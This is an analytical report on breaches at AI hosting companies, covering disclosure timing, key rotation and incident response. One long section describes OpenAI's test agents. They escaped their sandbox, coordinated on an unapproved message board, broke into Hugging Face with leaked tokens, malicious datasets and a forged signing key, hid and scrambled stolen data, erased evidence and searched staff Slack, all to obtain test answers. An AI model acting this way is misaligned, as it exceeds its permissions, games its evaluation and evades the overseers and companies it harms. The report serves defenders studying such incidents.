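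In its notice, Hugging Face did not disclose how many users or Spaces were affected, how the intruder got in, how long the access had lasted or whether anyone had used a stolen secret. Without a start date, a user who had stored an Amazon key could not tell how far back to check its use. Hugging Face reported only a suspicion, so time to confirmed scope cannot be calculated from the notice.

### Narrower tokens and a separate service for encryption keys

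The notice was more specific about changes to Hugging Face's systems. The company had completely removed organisation tokens, which belonged to a whole organisation, so records of their use did not show which member was responsible. It had also improved its detection of leaked tokens, which it could then cancel without waiting for the owner. Leaked tokens were a known problem. Kovacs recalls that in late 2023 a security startup found more than 1,600 Hugging Face tokens exposed in code repositories.

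Hugging Face's older "classic" tokens came in read and write versions, and both could reach everything their owner could. A fine-grained token carries a list of permissions, so it can be limited to reading one private model. Hugging Face had already made fine-grained tokens the default and planned to withdraw classic tokens once the new ones could do everything they did. In the case Wiz found, a token limited to one model would have exposed only that model instead of a thousand.

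Fine-grained tokens help only customers who choose narrow permissions, which takes some effort. A customer who makes a separate token for each program also has more tokens to replace after a breach, though each is simpler to replace because only one program depends on it.

The company had also put Spaces secrets under a key management service, which holds encryption keys apart from the data they protect and decrypts data only for approved programs. An intruder who copies the stored secrets then gets unreadable text. This protects much less against an intruder who takes over a program that can decrypt the secrets. At Railway, the attacker reached a machine holding a credential that could decrypt customers' variables. If the key management service logs each request, investigators may still be able to tell from the log whose secrets such an intruder read.

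### Braintrust's warning after one day

Braintrust discovered its breach on 4 May 2026 after a report of suspicious behaviour, according to SecurityWeek's *AI Firm Braintrust Prompts API Key Rotation After Data Breach*. An intruder had got into one of its Amazon cloud accounts, which probably gave access to the keys customers used for AI models. Braintrust locked the account, restricted access to related systems and replaced its internal secrets. It first notified customers by email on 5 May, one day after discovering the breach.

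The email told customers how to replace their keys and included indicators of compromise (traces such as an attacker's network addresses) to look for in their own logs. Paganini (2026), in *Braintrust security incident raises concerns over AI supply chain risks*, quotes the company as confirming that the breach affected one customer. Three more had reported suspicious spikes in their AI usage, which Braintrust was investigating with them. It had found no wider exposure, but as a precaution it wrote to every administrator whose organisation had stored an AI provider key. The investigation was still open on 9 May, so there is no date on which the scope was confirmed.

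Braintrust had to learn of the three spikes from its customers because, as with the keys on SAP AI Core, a host cannot see how a thief uses a stolen key elsewhere. If Braintrust had written only to the one confirmed customer, others would have had less reason to look at their bills. (It isn't clear whether the three noticed their spikes before or after the email.)

Braintrust also planned to record who changed each key and when. In a company with several administrators, each could then check whether a colleague had already replaced a key.

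### Replacing a key, step by step

Suppose a company has stored an Amazon key on a breached host so its application can use AI models there. Replacing the key takes five steps, and the host can do few of them.

The company first lists everything that uses the key, which may include developers' laptops and an automated testing system as well as the hosted application. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenCode Breach Could Affect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google* reproduces a checklist in which the security firm Safeguard tells customers to count every key they ever stored on the service, including those that other administrators added. Any program the company misses will fail when the old key stops working.

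It then creates a new key at Amazon. Safeguard recommends limiting the key to the projects that need it and setting a spending limit. After a key theft of its own, METR added spending alerts to its keys where it could.

The third step is deployment, which means getting the new key into the running programs. A program usually reads its settings when it starts, so a new key entered on the host's website has no effect until the program restarts. Railway's *Changelog #0314* (2026), published nine days after the company's first notice, introduced automatic restarts for customers who generate a new database or storage password through Railway. Customers who typed a password directly into a program's settings still have to update it themselves.

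Railway's customers had a harder problem on the day of the notice, because the company told them to replace all their keys immediately but had also paused deployments while it investigated (Cooper, 2026, *Security Disclosure*). A customer could revoke a key and let its product fail, or keep the product running on a key that a thief might also have. The pause may well have been necessary, since the attacker had come in through the system that builds customers' programs. But a host that expects to ask customers to replace their keys should plan a way for them to deploy new ones while other deployments are paused.

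Next, the company revokes the old key. Safeguard suggests creating the replacement first to avoid an outage, but Railway's guide for Amazon keys starts by disabling the old key, according to menow.fr's *Railway : vos clés AWS et Google Cloud nécessitent aussi des vérifications*. Safeguard's order suits routine rotation and keys that can do little damage. When a thief may already have a key with no spending limit, disabling it first seems worth the outage, since an hour's delay would have cost the Jet Night victim about $120,000.

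Revoking a key does not always cut off access at once. A program can exchange a Google Cloud key for temporary tokens, which can keep working for up to an hour after the owner disables the key. Disabling the whole service account (the identity the key belongs to) is more drastic because it also stops every legitimate program that relies on it. Safeguard advises customers to test the old key after revoking it to make sure it fails.

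Last, the company checks how the key was used by searching Amazon's activity log for new machines, new keys, new accounts, changed permissions and unusual spending. Anything the thief created will still be there after the key is disabled. An unfamiliar network address may suggest an intruder but doesn't prove there was one, because many of a host's customers can share the same outgoing addresses. A bill with no unusual charges doesn't rule out theft either, since a thief may have tested the key and not yet sold it.

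### Whom to warn

The companies differed most in whom they warned. OpenCode wrote only to the 1.4% of Console users it considered affected, while Railway publicly told all its users to replace everything.

| Company | Detection | First notice | Who received a warning | Extent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Week of 31 May 2024 | Emails by 31 May | Owners of revoked tokens by email, everyone by public post | No number in the notice |
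| Braintrust | 4 May 2026 | Email on 5 May | Every administrator with a stored AI provider key | One customer confirmed, three under investigation on 9 May |
| OpenCode | 16 or 17 October 2026 | Email on 17 October | Only users it considered affected | 1.4% of Console users |
| Railway | 20 October 2026 | Public post on 21 October | All users | At most 1.85% of workspaces |

Railway's detection date comes from its full account, *Incident Report* (Cooper, Saraceno and colleagues, 2026), which says engineers became aware of the intruder at 13:58 UTC on 20 October, nearly 31 hours before the public post. On 21 October, however, Cooper wrote that the company had detected the activity "earlier this morning". Both could be true if Railway only noticed on the second morning that the intruder had reached customers' keys.

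Warning everyone has the advantage of speed. Railway published its figure of 1.85%, or about 100,000 workspaces, on 10 November, 20 days after its first notice. The first key that Wiz traced was in heavy use by the fourth day. Northflank, which warned all its customers on the day Wiz alerted it, later confirmed that some had reported unauthorised use of their AI keys, according to Infobae.

The drawback of warning so widely is wasted work, since Railway's figures imply that it warned more than 50 workspaces for each one affected. Replacing a key is worthwhile if the chance that a thief has it, multiplied by the loss that replacement would prevent, is greater than the cost of the work. If replacing a key takes $200 of staff time and the chance of theft is 1.85%, the work pays only if it would prevent a loss of at least about $11,000. A thief could easily run up that much on an AI key without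 a spending limit, but not on one capped at $100.

The total losses also look small relative to the number of people warned. Divided among all of Railway's roughly 5.4 million workspaces, $740,000 is about 14 cents each. This average understates the danger because it counts only AI use and only what happened despite the warnings. Read and McCarthy also mention an alleged theft of about $371,000 in cryptocurrency with keys stored on Railway. Still, the low average suggests that telling all customers to replace everything with equal urgency is a poor use of their time.

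OpenCode's approach avoids this waste if the company is right about who was affected. It told users, "If you did not get an email you were not impacted". That was a confident claim to make the morning after a breach, especially in an old system that the company was shutting down. Safeguard advised users who had received no email to review their keys anyway. If OpenCode had missed someone, that person would have had a stolen key and been told they were unaffected, which is worse than an afternoon of unnecessary work.

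Braintrust's choice seems the best of the four for the first day. It wrote to everyone who had stored the kind of key the intruder could reach, without waiting to learn which keys the intruder had taken. A host can also tell customers which keys to replace first. Railway's attacker searched for variables whose names matched AI providers' keys, and favoured customers who stored many variables. Railway could have run much the same search to decide whom to contact first. Once a host learns from its logs who was affected, it can send those customers a second, more specific message, as Railway promised to do.

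A host may warn people sooner if delay costs it money. As of November, Amazon and Google had begun refunding Railway's customers, OpenAI was reviewing claims individually, and OpenRouter, which resells access to many models, was refusing refunds under its terms. Railway said it would cover whatever the providers did not refund.

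## Hugging Face in July 2026: an intrusion by OpenAI's test agents

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment, broke into Hugging Face's production systems and searched them for the answers to the test. Hugging Face stopped them on 13 July without knowing whose they were. Both companies later published accounts, and outside researchers found further traces that the agents had left in public, so there is more evidence about this breach than about most others at AI hosts. The accounts largely agree on how Hugging Face responded but are harder to reconcile on what the agents gained access to.

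### How a test reached Hugging Face

The test, ExploitGym, measures how well an AI model can find and exploit flaws in software. OpenAI ran it without the filters that normally stop its models from doing dangerous work, to find the limit of what they could do (OpenAI, 2026). The models were GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the research model did most of what followed. They worked as agents, programs that choose and carry out their own steps towards a goal, inside an isolated sandbox. The sandbox's only outside connection was an internal service for fetching software packages. From 8 July the agents used a previously unknown flaw in that service to reach the internet, and they guessed that Hugging Face might store ExploitGym's solutions.

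According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the agents coordinated the attack over several days on a shared message board that OpenAI had not approved. Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, a study of the evidence the agents left in public, puts their number at 700. Once one agent posted a stolen credential on the board, the others could use it.

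The agents got into Hugging Face partly by using real users' access tokens that were already exposed online. OpenAI reported in its technical account of 26 August that one agent found 14 of them in a public dataset on Hugging Face itself and confirmed that the accounts could upload files. Hugging Face had announced better detection of leaked tokens in 2024, but these still worked. The agents then uploaded datasets that made Hugging Face's processing software reveal secrets and, later, run their commands. The tokens and the datasets were thus parts of the same route, which the companies' first statements had not made clear. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* pointed out in July that OpenAI had described stolen credentials and an unknown flaw, while Hugging Face had described a malicious dataset.

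Control of one processing program should have given the agents little access. But noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* reports that a single stolen credential made them administrators of several clusters, because somebody had mistakenly put a shared account into a group with full rights. The agents also found a key that Hugging Face used to sign identity tokens, so they could make valid tokens instead of stealing them. In a passage that skybrian quotes in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, Hugging Face lists overly broad access and long-lived credentials among the weaknesses.

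Hugging Face thinks a capable human attacker could have found the same flaws. The agents differed mainly in how many paths they tried. Most of their actions achieved nothing, but a few of those paths worked. According to OpenAI, the agents went from controlling one program to controlling several clusters in under 13 hours.

### Detection over a weekend

The busiest day of the attack was Saturday, 11 July. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion*, an animated replay, counts 17,613 actions in total. According to noze's daily figures, 7,677 of them took place on Saturday and 3,892 on Sunday, together about two-thirds of the total.

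Hugging Face uses a language model to sort through its security alerts, and it says that correlating several signals exposed the intrusion. Afterwards it changed its alerting so that a serious signal would page a member of staff within minutes "any day of the week", which implies that it could not rely on this before. According to noze, several monitoring systems produced signals during the attack, but the alerts did not get the priority they should have, and nobody connected them while the attack was going on. That seems to contradict Hugging Face's account, but both could be true if the correlation came only near the end, after the agents had been inside for most of the weekend.

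The exact time of detection is uncertain. In its notice of Thursday 16 July, Hugging Face wrote that it had detected the intrusion "earlier this week", which suggests Monday 13 July. The agents' last recorded action came at 14:14 UTC that day, after the security team had cut off network access. If Monday is right, staff contained the intrusion less than a day after learning of it. The delay before detection did more harm. The agents first used the administrator credential at 22:43 UTC on Saturday, several hours after they had begun storing stolen material in public datasets. Paging a member of staff that evening might have stopped the agents before they controlled more than a few machines.

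Rob T. Lee of the security training organisation SANS writes that the agents' early probing produced signals that were individually too weak to justify an escalation. Lowering the threshold for each signal would have given staff too many false alarms. A better approach is to combine weak signals and page someone when the combination looks serious. Both parts have to work, and at Hugging Face the paging seems to have been the weaker part.

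### Replacing more than the known stolen secrets

Hugging Face fixed the flaws in its dataset processing, removed the agents from its clusters and replaced the credentials it knew they had taken. It then began replacing other secrets as a precaution.

The investigators' findings justified the wider replacement. The agents had scrambled much of the data they sent out. According to noze, a simple search of the logs recovered only 25% of the stolen secrets, and investigators found the rest after they worked out how to unscramble the traffic. If Hugging Face had replaced only the secrets found in the first search, three-quarters of the stolen secrets would have kept working.

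A stolen signing key is a harder problem, which Microsoft also faced after an earlier theft. Cancelling tokens does little good, because the thief can sign new ones. The key's owner has to replace it and make its systems reject everything the old key signed, including tokens its own programs use. Staff therefore have to find every system that trusts the old key.

The agents had also taken credentials for Hugging Face's private network, cloud accounts, code storage and staff messaging system. Swarm traces report that they searched the company's Slack for information about their test. An intruder with that access may also be able to read the staff's plans for removing it. There is no sign that these agents did this, but a response team has to assume it is possible and hold its discussions elsewhere until it has replaced the credentials.

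After the intrusion, Hugging Face blocked its containers from reaching Amazon's metadata service, which Wiz had exploited in 2024. The agents had used the same service from the machines that process datasets, so the company had apparently repaired the cluster that Wiz tested without making the same change on those machines.

### Why Hugging Face rebuilt a third of its infrastructure

Lee reports that Hugging Face rebuilt roughly a third of its infrastructure from clean images because it was unsure what the agents had left behind. ExploitGym consists of exercises in attacking software, so the test material the agents scattered across the machines was also attack code. Staff could not tell it apart from real rootkits, which are programs that hide an intruder's continuing access.

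Lee helped write the post-mortem that the Cloud Security Alliance (2026), an industry body, published at the end of July. It draws on a firsthand account from Hugging Face's response team and on a meeting of nearly 700 security chiefs on 23 July. According to the post-mortem, as reported in iTnews' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack mixed technical brilliance with incoherent noise*, the agents filled logs with thousands of lines of incoherent text, repeated steps that had already succeeded, and left pieces of the test in search logs.

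Normally an investigator examines each suspicious file and decides whether it is dangerous, but this works badly when there are very many files. To use invented numbers, if staff had 1,000 doubtful files to judge and a one in 1,000 chance each time of clearing something harmful, the chance of leaving at least one harmful file in place would be about 63%. Replacing the whole machine takes the same work however many doubtful files are on it, and staff don't have to understand any of them.

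OpenAI first tried limited repairs. It took its package service offline on 5 July after finding that agents had compromised it, removed a shared credential, blocked the flaws it knew of and resumed testing on 7 July. The next day, the agents found another way through the service. On 19 July, agents in a separate test found material that earlier agents had left in the service's storage, including a signing key, and used it to make themselves administrators again. OpenAI then began rebuilding the whole affected cluster.

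A host has to rebuild its machines from uncompromised images, and Hugging Face checked its container images and published packages against their expected digital fingerprints. Doing the same for customers' models raises further problems. Staff also need to copy the evidence before they wipe a machine, and a rebuilt machine that still accepts a stolen password is as exposed as the old one. Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026) therefore lists mass replacement of credentials next to "immutable infrastructure", meaning machines that staff replace from a standard image and never alter by hand. A host whose engineers have adjusted each machine individually for years would struggle to rebuild a third of them quickly.

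### Reconstructing about 17,600 actions

Hugging Face investigated what the agents had done using its own logs and, less commonly, some of the agents' logs. The agents had run the attack from a container they had taken over at another company, and Hugging Face retrieved the agents' logs from that container while trying to stop them.

The investigators worked out which commands the agents had sent and compared them with records from the dataset-processing machines and Hugging Face's public interfaces. They were able to unscramble most of the hidden data, partly because the agents had left their encryption keys behind. They sorted the actions into about 6,280 groups and listed every credential that appeared in them. Language models did much of this work, and Hugging Face estimates that it took hours instead of the usual days. Reading every action by hand, at two minutes each, would take one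 person nearly 15 working weeks.

Comparing the agents' logs with Hugging Face's own records was important because the logs were unreliable. An agent may record that a step succeeded when it failed, and Lee warns that these agents partly invented the evidence they left. A language model analysing the logs can also make mistakes. An investigator can trust a log entry much more if the machine's own record shows that it sent out a file at the same moment.

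The total of 17,600 is also a minimum, since it covers only what Hugging Face could recover. Swarm traces report that the agents tried to remove evidence of their work. Investigators can't be sure how much was never logged or was gone by the time they looked.

### Why hosted models refused to help

Hugging Face first sent the attack logs to commercial models over the internet, but the models' safety filters blocked the requests. noze identifies the models as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable. An investigator trying to understand a malicious program asks much the same questions as an attacker trying to improve it, such as what a piece of code does, how to unscramble it, and which systems it affects. The filters had access to the text of the requests but no way to determine who was asking or why.

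Hugging Face then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese laboratory Z.ai. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so Hugging Face could use it on its own machines without another company's filters. This also avoided giving another company a copy of the logs, which contained working credentials.

OpenAI later accepted Hugging Face into a programme that gives vetted defenders access to its models with fewer restrictions, but by then Hugging Face had done its first analysis. Lee advises testing an open-weight model before an incident because "an exception process is not a fallback". The Cloud Security Alliance recommends keeping such a model ready, as companies keep an emergency security firm on retainer.

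The refusals soon became part of a wider dispute about open models. Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breach reignites open-weights debate, raises liability questions* (2026) reports that the chipmaker Nvidia cited the refusals when it launched the Open Secure AI Alliance, which argues that defenders need powerful models they can inspect and control. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that open models might help attackers more than defenders in some cases, and that developers should test for this before release. Hugging Face wrote that it was not arguing against safety measures on hosted models.

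The episode is good evidence that a host needs a capable model that it can run itself and that will do forensic work. Pre-approved access to a model hosted elsewhere would solve the problem of refusals, but the host would still be sending live credentials to someone else. The episode is much weaker evidence about whether releasing the most powerful models openly makes the world safer, because that also depends on how attackers would use them.

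### What users learned, and when

Hugging Face told the public about the intrusion three days after containing it. The details came out over the following two months, many of them from OpenAI or outsiders.

| Date in 2026 | Event | What the public learned | What was still unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 July | Hugging Face cut off the agents | Nothing yet | Whose agents they were |
| 16 July | Hugging Face published its notice | An AI agent had reached some internal datasets and several credentials | Who ran it, and whether it had reached customer data |
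| 17 July | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its data was affected | Nothing new | OpenAI did not know of its own part |
| 20 July | The two companies matched stolen credentials | Nothing new | How much each had seen of the same attack |
| 21 July | OpenAI announced that its models were responsible | The cause and the apparent motive | Which data the agents had reached, and for how long |
| 27 July | Hugging Face published its technical timeline | Five customer datasets and some search records | Which other companies the agents had used |
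| 26 August | OpenAI published its technical report | 41 workers, four private code repositories, private dataset rows and missed warnings | Whether those rows came from the same five datasets |
| September | Reuters reported on activity in May | Agents had probed Hugging Face two months earlier | Whether other early activity had gone unnoticed |

On 16 July, Hugging Face advised users to replace their access tokens and review recent account activity. It had also reported the intrusion to law enforcement. The notice gave more detail than the one after the 2024 theft of Spaces secrets, and it described how the intruder had got in and moved around.

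However, the notice gave no dates for the "weekend" it mentioned, so users following its advice had to work out how far back to look. Those who checked only that weekend would have missed the agents' search for usable tokens on 10 July. The notice also had no list of suspicious addresses like the one in Braintrust's May email.

Public accounts don't make clear whether or when Hugging Face sent the direct messages it had promised affected parties, so the time to first notice is unknown. Those with the strongest claim to a message were the owners of the private datasets and the people whose exposed tokens the agents had collected.

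The companies traced the intrusion to OpenAI partly by luck. On 17 July, OpenAI wrote to Hugging Face only as a worried customer. Two days later, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to odd activity on its own network. On 20 July, its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with a third company, and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face answered that it had already replaced two of them during its own breach. It had also found the name of OpenAI's package server and the same storage account in its investigation. The software developer Simon Willison, who drew up a timeline from OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat conference, describes this exchange as how OpenAI learned it was responsible.

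If Hugging Face had found the server name by 16 July and published it, OpenAI might have recognised it at once and stopped the test earlier, perhaps before the agents took over more of OpenAI's network on the 19th. But a host has reason to be careful about publishing such names, because an address in an attacker's logs may belong to another victim, as one did here, and naming it could damage an innocent company. The host could avoid most of that risk by sending the names privately to the companies concerned.

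Hugging Face first said publicly what customer data the agents had accessed on 27 July, two weeks after containment, in its timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). The timeline's wording seems to have changed after that. In the version that skybrian quotes, the only customer content the agents accessed was "the set of ExploitGym/CyberGym challenge solutions stored in five datasets". (CyberGym is another test of hacking ability.) In the version that Schneier quoted on 3 August in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the agents accessed five datasets "whose names and files suggest a connection" to the two tests.

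The later wording is more cautious, since datasets that only appear connected with the tests could also contain other material. The loss of test solutions alone would matter mainly to people who run those tests. A customer who read the timeline in July would have had to compare it with the August version to notice the change. Hugging Face could have added a dated note listing corrections with very little effort.

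According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI on 27 June to activity that staff traced to agents using a message board, and the staff on call decided the test could continue. A month earlier, an internal team had seen agents use the board and reach the internet. OpenAI has acknowledged that some of these signals could have led to an earlier response.

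Independent researcher Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller found that OpenAI's agents had used two users' accounts to send unusual files to Hugging Face's servers as early as 13 May, according to *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*, a Reuters report that The Straits Times published in September. Other researchers agreed that this looked like probing but stressed that there was no evidence of a successful breach. OpenAI had mentioned part of the activity in August, and it told Hugging Face privately about the rest after Wiedermann-Moeller's discovery. Hugging Face, which Nvidia had recently acquired, did not answer Reuters' questions.

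Hugging Face's published reconstruction starts on 9 July, so it does not cover those two accounts. Their owners could have followed the July advice to review recent activity and still have seen nothing from May. The day of the first known action is a natural place to start an investigation, but once investigators identify the intruder, it makes sense to search older logs for the same intruder.

### What the agents reached

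Hugging Face and OpenAI describe the extent of the breach in different terms. Hugging Face's main claim is that the agents accessed five customer datasets and some operational records of searches on the dataset server, and that no other customer-facing models, datasets, Spaces or packages were affected.

OpenAI says its agents ran commands on 41 Hugging Face dataset-processing workers, gained full control of at least one production machine and downloaded four private code repositories. It says they also read rows from private datasets and copied CyberGym files of 16 and 731 megabytes.

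The two companies' accounts are mostly compatible. The workers and the code belong to Hugging Face, so they don't affect a count of customers' datasets. Both companies report that the agents took CyberGym material, and they agree that the motive was to cheat on the test. But a user who read only Hugging Face's sentence about customer content would get a poor idea of how deep the agents had gone. Private code matters to customers even if it contains none of their data, because anyone who has a copy can use it to find further weaknesses.

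It's less clear whether the private rows all came from the five datasets. OpenAI says an agent read ten protected rows from "a Hugging Face-hosted model evaluation dataset", but doesn't name the dataset. The two companies' accounts match if it was part of ExploitGym or CyberGym; otherwise, the agents reached at least one dataset that Hugging Face had not counted. A list of the five datasets or a joint statement from the companies would settle this.

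Other accounts differ. Help Net Security, citing the post-mortem, reports that the agents extracted three partial sets of CyberGym solutions from a private repository and none from ExploitGym. Both counts could be right if the agents opened five datasets but copied parts of only three. Lee reports that Hugging Face said no user data was taken. This is hard to reconcile with Hugging Face's own reference to "customer content", unless Lee meant personal data or relied on an earlier statement.

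The companies also differ on whether the agents changed any code in the repositories. According to noze, Hugging Face confirmed that the agents had been able to change its code, but its review found no unauthorised changes or branches (separate working copies of the code). OpenAI reports that an agent modified a private repository, proposed a change and triggered an automatic process that ran some of its code. Someone then closed the proposal and deleted the branch, and nothing reached production. Hugging Face may have meant that no unauthorised changes remained. Both accounts indicate that customers did not receive altered software.

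Hugging Face's evidence is stronger than the bare statement of "no evidence" that customers of other hosts have received. noze reports that the agents read an internal database but did not write to it, and that network traffic records rule out a bulk copy. Such records show how much data moved between machines, so they reveal large transfers much more reliably than small ones. These agents often sent data out in small pieces through ordinary websites.

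Anyone could also have copied some of what the agents took, because the agents passed material to each other through public datasets on Hugging Face. In SC Media's *Dead drops in public*, a threat-intelligence team describes how its automatic monitoring found two of these repositories during the attack and retrieved 510 of the 544 objects in them, including largely intact stolen files. The material came from less than nine hours of a campaign that lasted about 108 hours. Other companies' routine monitoring may have picked it up too. Encryption gave limited protection because the agents had been careless with their keys. A dataset's owner therefore can't tell from Hugging Face's list of what the agents accessed who else may now have a copy.

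No outside investigator has settled these differences. The Cloud Security Alliance relied on the two companies' accounts. METR studied how the agents behaved, and Swarm traces used public evidence, so neither audited Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI hired the security firm CrowdStrike to check its main findings, which makes its account somewhat more credible.

### Modal's customer and Modal's platform

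The agents ran their attack from a container hosted by Modal, a New York company that runs customers' code in the cloud. One customer had put a CyberGym application there that ran any code people sent it without requiring a login. The agents took full control of that customer's container. They later used stolen credentials to connect it to Hugging Face's private network, which let them get past some of the protections around its code.

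Akshat Bubna, Modal's chief technology officer, told Reuters that neither the platform nor its isolation had been compromised "in any way", according to Khaleej Times' *How OpenAI's rogue agent compromised a customer at a second tech firm* (2026). OpenAI's technical report supports this. The agents ran their code inside the customer's own container and did not get into the underlying platform, so Modal's other tenants were not exposed through it. Isolation held much better here than in Wiz's 2024 tests of Hugging Face, Replicate and SAP, though these agents may not have tried as hard to escape, since the container already gave them what they needed.

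In its timeline, Hugging Face first described the base as a sandbox "hosted on a third-party provider's infrastructure", which could suggest that the provider was at fault. By 3 August, it described the application as hosted by a user of that provider. The difference matters to the provider, Modal, because it sells isolation. A person familiar with the matter told Reuters that Modal was also one of four services on which the agents had used an account or an application. OpenAI promised to notify the owners of these services directly but did not name them all.

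The customer would normally be responsible for the login. But Modal's isolation protected only its own tenants, not Hugging Face, because the container could still connect to the internet. A host could block outgoing connections by default and let customers open the ones they need. This would inconvenience many customers whose legitimate programs download software or call other services, and a customer careless enough to leave out a login might well open everything. The restriction still seems worth having for an application like this one, which runs strangers' code and has little need to connect to other companies' systems.

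## Fireworks AI in October and November 2026: notice passed down a chain of companies

Fireworks AI had two breaches in October 2026. Many of its more than 10,000 customers have users of their own, so a warning about stolen data often had to go through another company before it reached the people affected. OpenAI had been in the middle of such a chain in November 2025, when an intruder took data about its users from Mixpanel, an analytics company. Three of Fireworks' customers, Uber, Notion and Cursor, have described what they lost and when they warned people, and the delays arose at different points in the chain.

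### Early October: Fireworks' credentials and Uber's drivers

On 6 October Fireworks found someone using its internal credentials without permission. It notified affected customers between 7 and 9 October and published a bulletin on the 9th, according to ITPro's *Thousands of driver's licenses exposed in Uber data breach*. The bulletin described access to "environment variables used in evaluation jobs" in a limited number of accounts, according to TechRadar's *Uber data breach sees hackers steal license information on thousands of drivers*. An evaluation job runs test questions through a model and scores the answers, and its variables often include keys to other services. Fireworks added that it had found no evidence of access to customers' models, datasets, training data, personal information or inference traffic.

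By then the intruder had already taken Uber drivers' personal information from a cloud storage environment that Uber had set up specifically for Fireworks' work. The intruder used Fireworks' credentials to copy images of driver's licences and text extracted from them, including names, addresses, dates of birth and licence numbers.

Uber's own security team oversaw this environment and had switched on alerts, but none went off. In a filing in Iowa that ITPro quotes, Uber's lawyer explained that the intruder had used valid credentials and "data flows enabled by the compromise on the service provider's system". In Uber's monitoring, the theft therefore resembled Fireworks' normal activity. *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026) advises companies to restrict each vendor's key to the vendor's own network. This stops a thief from using the key elsewhere, but it may not have helped Uber, because the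 filing suggests that the intruder worked through Fireworks' systems, in which case the requests would have come from the permitted network. An hourly limit on how many files the key could fetch might have helped more, although a company that trains models has good reason to fetch many files.

Uber's investigation dated the theft to 7 October, the day after Fireworks detected the intrusion. Fireworks told Uber on the 9th, and Uber immediately cut its data connections with Fireworks, so a warning on the 6th might have prevented the theft. Fireworks may not have known on the first day which customers were at risk, but it knew that somebody was using its internal credentials. It could have asked every customer that had given it access to outside storage to suspend that access for a few days.

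Fireworks' public statement of 9 October is hard to reconcile with what happened to Uber. The most charitable reading is that Fireworks meant data on its own systems, whereas the licences were in storage that Uber controlled. Even so, other customers in Uber's position could have taken the bulletin to mean that their data was safe. Fireworks updated the bulletin on 9 November to say that it had at first known only of access to stored secrets, and had since discovered effects on account and billing information and, for a limited set of accounts, on datasets and incomplete models.

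Uber determined on 13 October that the intruder had accessed drivers' personal information, according to Gil's *Hackers Stole Thousands of Uber Drivers' Data Through an AI Startup*. The notice Uber filed in California is dated 10 November, four weeks later. Uber offered the drivers free credit monitoring if they signed up within 90 days of the date on their letter.

Uber did not at first publish a national total, so reporters added up the numbers that individual states released. The figures from Massachusetts, South Carolina and Rhode Island came to 7,870. A later count by ITPro reached 16,236. Then a filing in Oregon gave the full figure of 149,346 people, according to UA.News' *Uber reports data breach affecting nearly 150,000 drivers*. The published number grew because the states released their figures at different times, so the increase doesn't mean that Uber kept finding more victims.

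### Late October: development machines at another cloud company

On 23 October, criminals attacked the outside cloud company from which Fireworks rented its research and development machines. The next day, the attackers reached those machines and ran what Fireworks calls an "unauthorized workload", which exposed more customer data. Fireworks detected this the same day. *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026) summarises the November bulletin and adds that Fireworks has seen no successful intrusion into its customer-facing systems since 25 October.

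If that is right, Fireworks contained the intrusion within about a day. Even so, Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026) reports that a person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg the breach included tens of thousands of files, some containing customer data.

Fireworks links the early-October breach to a criminal group that wanted to resell access to AI models. 杨 attributes both breaches to this group, while Claims Journal reports that Fireworks gave no information about who was responsible for the later one.

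It is also difficult to tell exactly what the intruders took in each breach, because the lists in the press overlap.

| | Early October | Late October |
|---|---|---|
| Way in | Internal Fireworks credentials | An outside cloud company, then Fireworks' development machines |
| Detected | 6 October | 24 October |
| Secrets | Variables from evaluation jobs, and secrets from a limited set of accounts | Not listed separately |
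| Billing | Account and billing information | Billing information, invoices and payment history |
| Datasets | From a limited set of accounts | Yes, number of accounts not given |
| Model weights | Incomplete models from a limited set of accounts | "Other AI-related data", which may include weights |
| Known victims | Uber | Probably Notion |

Cursor is not in the table because it has not said in which breach the intruder obtained its key. The billing records did not include card numbers, which Fireworks does not store.

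Fireworks has not named the owners of the incomplete models. One possible owner is Cursor, whose security page said it hosted its own custom models on Fireworks (Willison, 2025). Cursor has said what the attacker took and what was safe, but did not mention weights in either case. It is also unclear whether "incomplete" means partly trained models or partial files. A model saved halfway through training usually works, though less well than the finished one, whereas half of a model's file may be of little use by itself. Owners would want to know which it was, since nobody can take back copied weights.

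### Notion's calendar

Notion's dates are the most complete of the three, and they show how the story changed on the way down the chain.

| Date | What happened | Days since detection |
|---|---|---|
| 24 October | Fireworks detected the intrusion into its development machines | 0 |
| 2 November, evening | Fireworks told Notion about a small dataset, which appeared to be synthetic test data | 9 |
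| 3 November | Notion disconnected from Fireworks and deleted its data there | 10 |
| 6 November | Fireworks warned that the attackers might have reached real customer data | 13 |
| 8 November | Fireworks confirmed the final dataset, which included Notion AI transcripts | 15 |
| 9 November | Notion began writing to affected customers | 16 |
| 11 November | Notion revoked keys to its own service that it had found in the transcripts | 18 |
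| 12 November | Notion alerted other companies whose keys it had found there | 19 |

Notion's own customers got their first notice and the confirmed scope together, on the sixteenth day.

The counts of nine days to Notion's first notice and fifteen to confirmed scope assume that the intruder took the transcripts in the late-October breach. UA.News' *Cyberattack on Fireworks AI exposed Notion customers’ chats*, which draws on TechCrunch, attributes the theft to that breach, which involved the cloud company and the development system. UA.News' *Notion Confirms Leak of User Correspondence Due to Fireworks AI Hack* and ITPro attribute it to the earlier breach, which involved the misuse of internal credentials. If they are right, the intervals become 27 and 33 days. The late-October breach seems more likely, because between 7 and 9 October Fireworks contacted the customers it knew the earlier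 breach had affected, and Notion reports hearing nothing until November.

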